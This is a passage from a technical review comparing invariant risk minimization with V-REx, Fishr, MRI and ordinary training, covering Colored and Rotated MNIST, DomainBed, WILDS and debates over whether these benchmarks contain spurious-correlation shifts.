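With a batch of 64 images, the error in the estimated derivative is about as large as the derivative itself. Multiplying the derivatives from two separate batches gives a penalty estimate that is correct on average but still very noisy at each step.

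An experiment by Ramé and colleagues supports this explanation. Their method, Fishr, compares the variances of gradients between environments, and in DomainBed they smoothed each variance with a running average over many batches. With the reversed environment held out and oracle selection, smoothing raised Fishr's accuracy from 34.0% to 58.9%. It also raised the accuracy of V-REx, which compares the environments' average losses, from 55.2% to 59.9%. Ramé and colleagues suspect that small batches otherwise hide the slight difference between 80% and 90% colour agreement. Delaying the penalty with a warm-up made less difference. Without smoothing, it raised Fishr's accuracy from 29.5% to 34.0%, about one standard error.

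Very large batches can lower accuracy too. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, trained seven variants of IRM on Colored MNIST with the full 50,000 images per step and again with 1,024. The smaller batch improved all seven, raising their average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed for large-batch training helped less. The best of them, which steers training away from sharp minima, reached 67.6%.

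Zhang, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gain to randomness that helps training escape poor local minima. The number of updates may also matter, since one pass through the data gives 49 updates at the smaller batch size and only one at the larger. Their result doesn't conflict with that of Ramé and colleagues, because a batch of 1,024 split evenly between two environments gives each 512 images, enough for the penalty to stand out from the noise.

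### Testing at several colour strengths

Most studies of Colored MNIST report accuracy at a single colour strength, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tested at 19 strengths, with disagreement between 5% and 95%. They report the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst accuracies.

| Method | Average, full batch | Gap, full batch | Average, batch of 1,024 | Gap, batch of 1,024 |
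|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 3.4 | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 3.8 | 68.4 | 1.7 |
| Fishr | 67.5 | 4.4 | 68.7 | 2.1 |
| IRM Games | 65.7 | 8.8 | 67.7 | 1.7 |

ERM averaged 49.2% with a gap of 90.7 points, almost exactly what a colour-only rule would score. ERM on greyscale digits averaged 73.4% with a gap of 0.3 points.

With the smaller batch, all seven variants scored between 67.7% and 68.8%, so the choice of penalty matters little once training is adequate. Even the best variant scored more than 4 points below the greyscale network.

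The wider test changes the ranking at full batch size. IRM Games, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages their outputs, beat Fishr and IRMv1 at 90% disagreement but was the worst of the three below 40%. Its accuracy was higher when colour was misleading, which suggests that it had learned to predict the opposite of what colour indicated instead of ignoring colour.

Nineteen environments are more than this test needs. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and $d$ its accuracy on the rest. When a fraction $\beta$ of the images disagree, the overall accuracy is

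$$(1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,d$$

This is a straight line in $\beta$, so two test environments would determine it, apart from sampling error. The average over the 19 strengths is $(a+d)/2$, and the gap is 0.9 times the difference between $a$ and $d$.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also propose a revised objective, BLOC-IRM. It fits a classifier $w^e$ to the features in each environment, averages these into one classifier $w^*$, and trains the features with

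$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(w^* \circ \Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w} R^e(w^* \circ \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Unlike IRMv1, BLOC-IRM brings back a classifier that adapts as the features change. In practice, each $w^e$ takes only one gradient step at a time. On a dataset of coloured objects built like Colored MNIST, BLOC-IRM averaged 66.0%, IRMv1 64.4% and ERM 41.1%. On another dataset, which pairs each small photograph with a misleading digit, the figures were 63.7%, 61.5% and 40.4%.

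The new objective did not remove the sensitivity to model size. On Colored MNIST, nearly all the methods, including BLOC-IRM, lost accuracy when the hidden layers were wider than the usual 390 units. None of the study's seven datasets contains rotated digits.

### V-REx: equal risks

V-REx replaces IRM's penalty with a simpler one. For two environments $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\left(R^A - R^B\right)^2$$

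so it pushes the average loss to be the same in both. On the coloured digits, a colour-only rule with logits of $\pm m$ has losses that differ by $0.1m$, and its penalty is $0.01m^2$. A shape-only rule has equal losses whatever its confidence, because shape agrees with the label equally often in both environments.

A network that uses only shape therefore doesn't face the barrier that can trap IRMv1 at a constant output. But V-REx also failed when trained from random weights in the tests by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, reaching only 53.1%, so the barrier can't be the only problem. A new network's outputs depend on both colour and shape, and the penalty acts on these mixed outputs from the first step.

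In the original coloured-digit setup, Ramé and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 67.2% for V-REx, slightly above IRM's 65.6%. When they removed the label flips, V-REx reached 95.3% and beat both ERM and IRM. This fits the earlier suggestion that the barrier, which V-REx lacks, holds IRM back on clean labels.

Equal risk differs from IRM's goal and can favour the shortcut. In the three-variable example, the invariant predictor has errors of 10 and 20 because $Y$ is noisier in one environment. The only linear predictor with equal errors is $\hat{Y} = X_2$, whose error is 1 in both. With a large enough penalty weight, V-REx would therefore rely on $X_2$, the input that IRM is meant to reject. V-REx suits the coloured digits because their labels are equally noisy in every environment.

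### Fishr: equal gradient variances

Fishr computes the gradient of the loss separately for each training example. Let $v_e$ be the list of variances of these gradients in environment $e$, with one entry for each network weight, and let $\bar{v}$ be the average of these lists over the environments. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left\| v_e - \bar{v} \right\|^2$$

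In a two-class problem, the gradient for the final layer's bias is the predicted probability minus the label. The average of its square is the mean squared error, so for this one weight Fishr does nearly the same thing as V-REx. For the weight on a feature $z_k$, the gradient is also multiplied by $z_k$. If $z_k$ is 1 for red images and 0 for green ones, Fishr equalises the error on red images as well as the overall error. Ramé and colleagues therefore describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features. They also show that gradient variances closely track the curvature of the loss, so Fishr makes the loss surfaces of the environments more alike near the final weights.

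The table gives accuracy on the original coloured digits, in per cent, depending on which gradients the penalty compares.

| Gradients compared | Training | Test | Test on greyscale digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Final classifier only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Feature layers only | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

All three versions beat IRM, even with settings tuned for IRM. The highest test score is 73.8%, but that network does 8 points better when colour misleads than in training. It probably uses colour in reverse, as IRM Games seems to, so the highest score is not the best sign of invariance. The version that compares only the classifier's gradients has the most even results.

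### Colour and rotation compared

Ramé and colleagues report DomainBed results for V-REx and Fishr on both digit datasets. Their figures, given below, are percentages averaged over all the held-out environments.

| Method | Coloured, oracle | Coloured, training validation | Rotated, oracle | Rotated, training validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 51.5 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 52.0 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
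| V-REx | 67.0 | 51.8 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 52.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

With oracle selection, the two newer penalties beat ERM by 9 to 11 points on the coloured digits and by at most 0.1 on the rotated ones. They reduce IRM's small deficit on rotated digits, but that is no reason to prefer a penalty to ERM there.

The reasons are the same as for IRM. Once a network fits the training digits, V-REx has no difference in loss left to reduce, and the gradients that Fishr compares shrink towards zero. Neither penalty depends on what the network does at a new angle.

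These penalties also don't solve the problem of choosing settings without test data. When the environment with reversed colours was held out and settings were chosen by validation on the training environments, V-REx scored 10.2% and Fishr 10.1%, about the same as a colour-only model. Ramé and colleagues defend oracle selection by arguing that a sensible user would label a few examples from the new environment before relying on a model. That is reasonable advice where such examples exist, but a user who has them no longer faces an entirely unseen environment.

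Combining penalties helps further with colour. When Ramé and colleagues matched the means of the gradients as well as their variances, accuracy on the reversed colours rose from 58.9% to 66.3%. Dong and colleagues also sort the values in each dimension before comparing them, so that they compare the whole distribution and not only its mean and variance. Their combined method helped greatly with colour but hardly at all with rotation.

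### The reciprocal twin of IRM

IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same in every environment. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reverses this and requires the average output for a given label to be the same. The paper calls the new principle MRI. With $o$ for the network's output, the two conditions are

$$\text{IRM: } \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid o] \text{ is equal across } e, \qquad \text{MRI: } \mathbb{E}_e[o \mid Y] \text{ is equal across } e$$

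The practical version, MRI-v1, penalises differences between environments in the number $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]$. For a linear predictor this number is linear in the weights, so with squared error or cross-entropy the training problem is convex and has no false minima. If there are more training environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough, MRI-v1 provably removes all those features from a linear predictor.

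MRI makes a stronger assumption than IRM. It requires the class proportions and the distribution of the stable features to be the same in every environment, while IRM allows the frequency of the stable features to vary. Colored MNIST satisfies both of MRI's requirements.

The paper trains each principle in two ways. The usual way adds a squared penalty with a large weight. The other, the augmented Lagrangian method, uses

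$$L + \mu\,\|c\|^2 + \eta^\top c$$

where $L$ is the training error, $c$ lists the amounts by which the predictor violates the constraints, and $\eta$ is a list of multipliers. The multipliers build up for as long as a violation persists, so $\mu$ can stay at about 10. The table gives results on the original Colored MNIST.

| Method | Test accuracy, plain penalty | Test accuracy, augmented Lagrangian | Test loss, augmented Lagrangian |
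|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 23% | 66% | 0.69 |
| MRI-v1 | 63% | 65% | 0.64 |

Both IRMv1 runs use the same principle and data, so the rise in accuracy from 23% to 66% is clear evidence that the training caused the lower score. IRMv1's test loss is still no better than that of a network that gives both classes a probability of one half, so the probabilities it assigns are still poor. A network trained without the colour clue had a loss of 0.58. MRI-v1 gets closer to that loss and depends much less on the training method.

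On rotated digits, MRI's penalty can stay above zero even when the training error is zero, because a network can classify correctly at every training angle but give larger outputs on average at some angles than at others. Making those averages equal provides little evidence of how the network will perform at an unseen angle, however, and the paper notes that MRI, like IRM, needs environments that overlap substantially. The paper's main image tests use coloured digits and artificial wave patterns, so they don't show how MRI performs under rotation.

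### Starting from richer features

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou leave the penalties alone and change the features that training starts from. Their algorithm, nicknamed Bonsai, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the pooled data and stop before it overfits. Divide the training images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to minimise the larger of the average losses on the two groups. The first network's features fail on one group, so the new network has to find others.
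3. If more rounds are needed, divide the images again by the new network's mistakes and repeat with all the groups so far.
4. Train one final network, with a separate linear output layer for each earlier network, to reproduce all their predictions. Its features then include everything the earlier networks found.

On the coloured digits, the first network relies mainly on colour, so it mostly misclassifies images whose colour does not match the label. To do well on both these images and the ones the first network got right, the second network has to use shape. The final network then represents both colour and shape, and IRM only has to select between them.

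The table gives test accuracy in per cent for different starting points. In the last column, training adjusted only the classifier on top of the rich features.

| Method | Random weights | ERM first | Rich features | Rich features, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

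A network trained without the colour clue reached 72.1%. With fixed rich features, the penalty methods come within about 2 or 3 points of that, but ERM doesn't. The penalty is therefore still needed to reject colour, and it works well once shape is easily available. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou used test accuracy to choose the penalty weights and, in the second column, the length of ERM training. With that help, ERM training is nearly as good a start as rich features, but rich features don't depend on guessing the right length.

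Another experiment reversed the noise levels so that shape predicted the training labels better than colour. With fixed rich features, IRMv1 reached 80.3% accuracy, V-REx 84.0% and ERM 71.7%. A rival method designed to learn the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0%, because that feature was now colour.

Bonsai has far fewer mistakes to learn from on rotated digits. If the first network makes no mistakes on the training or validation images, the algorithm stops, because the features already work in every training environment. ERM makes almost none on rotated digits, leaving perhaps one image in a hundred for the second round. Those images are mostly hard to read, and none shows a digit at the held-out angle.

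## Tests on photographs and other natural data

Researchers designed the shifts in the coloured and rotated digits, whereas photographs, tissue samples and online comments differ naturally between sources. Tests on natural data are therefore a better guide to how IRM would perform in practice. In the main comparisons on such data, IRM rarely beats ERM and sometimes does far worse. Researchers disagree about what this means, because many of the datasets may lack the kind of shift that IRM addresses.

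### DomainBed's photographs and drawings

Besides the two digit tasks, DomainBed contains five datasets of photographs and drawings. For every run on these five, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and train it further with ERM or IRM. The table gives accuracy in per cent under training-environment validation, with standard errors over three repetitions.

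| Dataset | Environments | Classes | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 5 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 65 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras in four places | 10 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 |
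| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 345 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 |

IRM leads on two datasets and trails on three. The gaps on PACS and DomainNet are about 2.5 standard errors and the others are smaller, so with three repetitions none of the five gaps is significant at the 5% level. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found the same pattern in separate runs in 2020. IRM led by 0.7 points on both VLCS and Terra Incognita and trailed on the other three datasets, including by 5.5 points on DomainNet.

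IRM's two small leads depend on the selection rule. When the settings are chosen by leaving out one training environment or by oracle selection, ERM is ahead on all five datasets. IRM trails by an average of 1.7 points under training-environment validation, 2.2 under the leave-one-out rule and 4.4 under oracle selection. Oracle selection yielded IRM models that were much better than ERM's on the coloured digits, but not on any of these datasets.

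On DomainNet, IRM does worse when test data is used to select the model (28.0%) than when it is not (33.9%). This oracle selection has to use the final step of each run, so the drop may mean the penalty damaged the network as training went on. V-REx shows a similar drop, from 33.6% to 30.1%.

The number of classes may help explain why DomainNet is so hard for IRM. As on the digits, the penalty rises to a peak and then falls as the network's margin $m$ over the wrong classes grows. With $K$ classes, the peak is at the margin that satisfies

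$$m = 1 + (K-1)\,e^{-m}$$

and its height is $(m-1)^2$. That comes to 0.08 for two classes, 0.8 for the seven in PACS, 5.4 for the 65 in Office-Home and 12.7 for the 345 in DomainNet. A penalty weight that is harmless with two classes can therefore be a serious obstacle with hundreds. IRM's largest deficits are on the two datasets with the most classes, although five datasets are too few to establish the link, and a long enough warm-up would let the network get past the peak before the weight rises.

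Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that it can't be proved in general that a method does not outperform ERM. Such a claim holds only for the setting tested, and readers have to judge whether that setting is relevant. In their tests on photographs and drawings, every method trains on images with randomly altered colours, and one image in ten is turned grey. Their 2020 version describes such augmentation as a way of removing features. If colour is a shortcut in some of these datasets, the augmentation has already weakened it for ERM, leaving less of the problem for IRM to correct.

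"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" also questions whether the datasets are realistic. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons, so the paper suggests tests such as medical images from different hospitals.

### Shifts found in practice

*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets of this more realistic kind, with environments such as hospitals, countries and camera locations. The datasets were selected because ordinary training (ERM) loses a lot of accuracy on them in new environments, which leaves room for a better method to improve. On satellite images, for instance, ERM scores 32.3% in the worst region, but a model whose training data include images from the test period scores 48.6% on the same test.

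WILDS also offers a better way to choose settings. Most of its datasets include a validation set from a third group of environments, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. The researchers used these sets to tune IRM's penalty weight and decide when to stop training. This approach requires extra labelled environments, but none from the test set.

The table gives the results for the nine datasets on which IRM was tested, with standard deviations over at least three runs in brackets. Most of the figures are accuracies or similar scores out of 100, but the one for poverty mapping is a correlation.

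| Dataset | Task | Environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals | Camera traps | 31.0 (1.3) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue | Hospitals | 70.3 (6.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1 | Identify genetic treatments of cells | Laboratory batches | 29.9 (0.4) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict test results for molecules | Molecular scaffolds | 27.2 (0.3) | 15.6 (0.3) |
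| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Identities mentioned | 56.0 (3.6) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Years and regions | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | Countries, urban or rural | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings | Reviewers | 53.8 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | Code repositories | 67.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

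ERM outperforms IRM on eight of the nine datasets. Repeated runs on Camelyon17 vary so much that the six-point gap there means little, and the gaps on PovertyMap, FMoW and Amazon are small. But IRM is clearly worse on iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150.

RxRx1 is the most puzzling of these, because the theory predicts that IRM and ERM will perform equally well. Every laboratory batch contains one sample for each of the 1,139 treatments, so knowing the batch doesn't help a network predict the treatment, just as knowing the angle doesn't help it predict a rotated digit. Yet IRM's accuracy is almost three quarters lower than ERM's. The formula above puts the penalty's peak at 20.5 for this many classes, and at 9.5 for the 182 species in iWildCam, so training difficulties are a plausible cause.

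The results on molecules need another explanation, since each of the 128 labels is a yes-or-no question. The molecules come from more than 40,000 training environments, and a batch can include only a few examples from any one of them. On the coloured digits, IRM's penalty already had more noise than signal when there were eight images per environment. CORAL also fell to 17.9 on the molecules, so the problem isn't specific to IRM.

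CivilComments is the exception, and on the face of it the best evidence for IRM outside the digit datasets. Classifiers trained to recognise toxic comments tend to treat the mere mention of some demographic groups as a sign of toxicity, which is a well-known spurious correlation. IRM beats ERM by 10 points in accuracy on the group of comments where each model does worst.

The WILDS paper attributes IRM's gain to sampling rather than to the penalty, because its implementation of IRM showed the network comments from rare groups more often than ERM did. The other results support this explanation. CORAL, which was implemented with the same sampling, scored 65.6%, almost the same as IRM, and Group DRO, which directly increases the weight of the worst group, reached 70.0%. Testing whether the penalty contributes anything would require comparing IRM with ERM trained on the same resampled comments.

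Even a penalty that succeeds in training may not help in a new environment. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) describes two common patterns. In one, the features become invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones. In the other, the features become more invariant everywhere, but those of images from unseen environments become less useful. IRM's objective would allow the first pattern on rotated digits.

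### The case for ordinary training on a strong network

These results could mean that invariance penalties are unnecessary. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL, and their experiments suggest that the choice of network matters more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on the five picture datasets by about 5 points, while CORAL, the best of the 13 alternatives to ERM, gained 1.3 points over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the performance of networks pretrained on ImageNet in new environments depends mainly on their accuracy on ImageNet.

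A wider pattern, called *accuracy on the line*, supports this view. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on new data from the training environments against their accuracy in a different environment, the points often fall along a rising line. If this pattern held everywhere, anyone who wanted a robust model could build the most accurate one and ignore environments.

Pretraining may make ERM look better than it is. Yu (2024) argues in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that supervised pretraining on ImageNet leaks information about the test environment. The effect was strongest when that environment resembled ImageNet and absent when it was very different. DomainBed's figures for PACS fit this account. ERM scores 97.2% when photographs are the held-out environment, but between 79.3% and 84.7% on sketches, cartoons and art. Photographs may also be easier to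 classify, so the figures alone don't prove a leak.

IRM and ERM start from the same pretrained network, so a leak doesn't give ERM an unfair advantage. But it means the network has already learned something about the "unseen" environment, which leaves any method less to improve. Yu notes that training from scratch would be the safest test, but that datasets like PACS and VLCS are too small for it and that few people now train that way.

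### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

By contrast, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks can't show whether a method rejects spurious correlations. They derive the conditions under which a new environment reveals that a model relies on a spurious feature. Accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows accuracy on the line doesn't meet them.

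The related paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test environment.

Colored MNIST shows why a small change is not enough. In training, a colour-only model scores 85% and a shape-only model 75%. Suppose colour agrees with the label in a fraction $q$ of the test images. The colour model then scores $q$ at test, and the shape model still scores 75%:

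| Colour agrees with label at test | Colour model | Shape model | Better model at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% | Colour |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | Shape |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | Shape |

In the first row, colour is less reliable at test than in training, but the model that relies on it still scores higher. A benchmark built this way would contain a correlation shift and still favour models that use the shortcut. The model that is better in training becomes worse at test only when $q$ falls below 75%.

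Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the researchers audited image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments. Ye and colleagues' direct measurements of the two shifts are consistent with the audit's results.

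Stanford HAI's account includes a medical example that would make a suitable test. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. It would miss patients who had not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis matters most. Like colour in Colored MNIST, the tube is an effect of the label. IRM could in principle learn to ignore the tube, provided the training hospitals differed in how often patients had one by the time of the X-ray.

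Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers choose benchmarks without accuracy on the line and stop averaging results across datasets. They list the few existing datasets that qualify and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change a correlation.

Some later benchmarks instead emphasize changes in the input over changes in its relation to the label. In *NICO++*, Zhang (2023) measured how much the images differ between environments and how much the relation between image and label differs. Of the datasets compared, the new one had the largest differences in images and the smallest differences in that relation. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for testing IRM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares nine methods on six datasets that combine several types of input, and adds tests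 with corrupted and missing inputs. These tests also make the input unfamiliar without necessarily changing its relation to the label.

Accuracy on the line is not a perfect diagnostic, because it can hide harmful correlations when a test set mixes different kinds of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of test examples on which the line disappears. In widely used benchmarks, they found groups where models that were more accurate in training were less accurate at test, and some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A search designed to find such groups will tend to find something, so the groups' size and the common theme of their examples are better evidence than their existence.

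This finding complicates the earlier audit. If a dataset shows accuracy on the line overall but the reverse in half of its examples, it contains harmful spurious correlations that the usual average hides. Researchers could then test IRM on those examples instead of looking for a new dataset.

The other problem is that the pattern depends on how the models were trained. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can turn the rising line into a falling one. They trained networks on coloured digits and tested them on digits with clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. The line fell when the networks had memorised noisy training labels, but rose when the labels were clean or training stopped before the networks memorised the noise. The paper also reports a falling line on satellite images from the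 collection behind FMoW. The same dataset can therefore look suitable or unsuitable as a test of spurious correlations, depending on the labels and the length of training.

The argument about benchmarks explains IRM's ties with ERM better than it explains IRM's losses. The two methods should tie under covariate shift, so a tie is weak evidence about how IRM handles shortcuts. But the absence of a shortcut doesn't explain why IRM scores 8.2% on RxRx1 when ERM scores 29.9%. A user who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect would have to consider the risk that IRM does much worse than ERM.

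### Reasoning, model editing and graphs

Recent work has applied invariance beyond image classification, usually in a form quite different from IRMv1. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) apply it to a small language model that learns to reason from a larger one. The larger model reduces each of 50,000 problems to its logical structure, then rewrites it as a problem in each of four environments: mathematics, medicine, law and science.

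Their method, IGA, adds no penalty to the loss. For each weight in the network, it computes the gradient separately in the four subjects, takes the average $\bar{g}$ and the variance $V$, and updates the weight with

$$\bar{g}\, e^{-\tau V}$$

Weights on which the subjects disagree therefore change more slowly. Cheng and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5, so the method halves an update when $V$ is about 1.4. How much it shrinks updates in practice depends on the scale of the gradients.

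They also tested IRM itself as a baseline. On four reasoning benchmarks, its accuracy on unfamiliar problems was 2.4 to 4.0 points higher than that of ERM, with standard deviations below one point. This looks like the clearest gain for IRM on natural data, but the training data may explain it. Three of the benchmarks also appear in an experiment that separates the effect of the data from that of the method:

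| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM baseline | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| One subject only | 65.8 | 61.9 | 70.9 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| Four subjects, plain average of gradients | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| IGA | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

Averaging the gradients of the four subjects is ordinary training on the rewritten problems, and it beats IRM by about 6 points. The ERM baseline scores almost the same as a model trained on one subject, which suggests that it didn't benefit from the rewritten problems. IRM needs several environments, so it presumably had more varied data than the ERM baseline, and its lead over that baseline isn't evidence that the penalty helped. If IRM was trained on all four subjects, the penalty made the model worse.

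IRM also raised accuracy on familiar problems, by an average of 1.8 points across the four benchmarks, compared with 3.0 on unfamiliar ones. On the coloured digits, by contrast, IRM's training accuracy fell a great deal when it rejected the shortcut. More than half of the 3.0-point gain therefore looks like general improvement rather than the removal of a shortcut.

IGA gains about 4 points over plain averaging. Like the matching methods that did well on rotated digits, it uses information about which examples are versions of the same thing. When Cheng and colleagues grouped unrelated problems instead, accuracy fell by 5.8 points. They also found that accuracy rose by about 10 points when versions of the same problem appeared in both training and test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz removed the same kind of leak from Rotated MNIST.

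Model editing aims to correct a fact a model has learned without retraining it or disturbing its other knowledge. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats editing models that handle both images and text as a problem of new environments. The environments are different kinds of prompt rather than separately collected datasets. For example, if an edit uses a picture of a tabby cat to teach the model how a mirror works, the lesson should extend to a dog in front of a mirror but not affect questions about counting.

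Their framework, ODEdit, works as an addition to existing editing methods, which are its natural baselines. It combines several terms:

- an error term for the edited fact
- a penalty on changes to the model's answers to unrelated prompts
- a penalty on differences between the features of the edited prompt and those of its rephrasings
- a total-variation penalty, which limits how strongly the result depends on the environment

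Su and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to IRM, but it is only loosely related, because their objective minimises the error under the worst choice of classifier. The third term is a form of distribution matching. They report that ODEdit makes edits more effective, but an improvement over the underlying editor reflects the combined effect of all the terms, so it is not evidence for IRMv1.

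Some recent work on graphs abandons IRM. A molecule can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms, and a small group of these atoms may determine a chemical property. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* that most methods for finding such groups use IRM's framework. These methods need either environment labels, which are expensive to obtain, or artificial environments, which are unreliable.

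Their method, IDG, uses no environment labels. It assumes that the part of the graph that causes the label varies less between environments than the rest. When Qiu and colleagues randomly replaced some of a graph's edges, the size of a trained network's internal features and its accuracy both fell, and more so as more edges changed. IDG therefore uses feature size to measure variation, and looks for the part of each graph that produces the largest features. Qiu and colleagues report that it consistently beat the best existing methods on two standard benchmarks, so the baselines include relatives of IRM designed for graphs.

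IDG's assumption suits a different kind of shift from the one IRM was designed for. In Colored MNIST, the distribution of colours is the same in every environment, so selecting the part of the input with the most stable distribution would not favour shape over colour.
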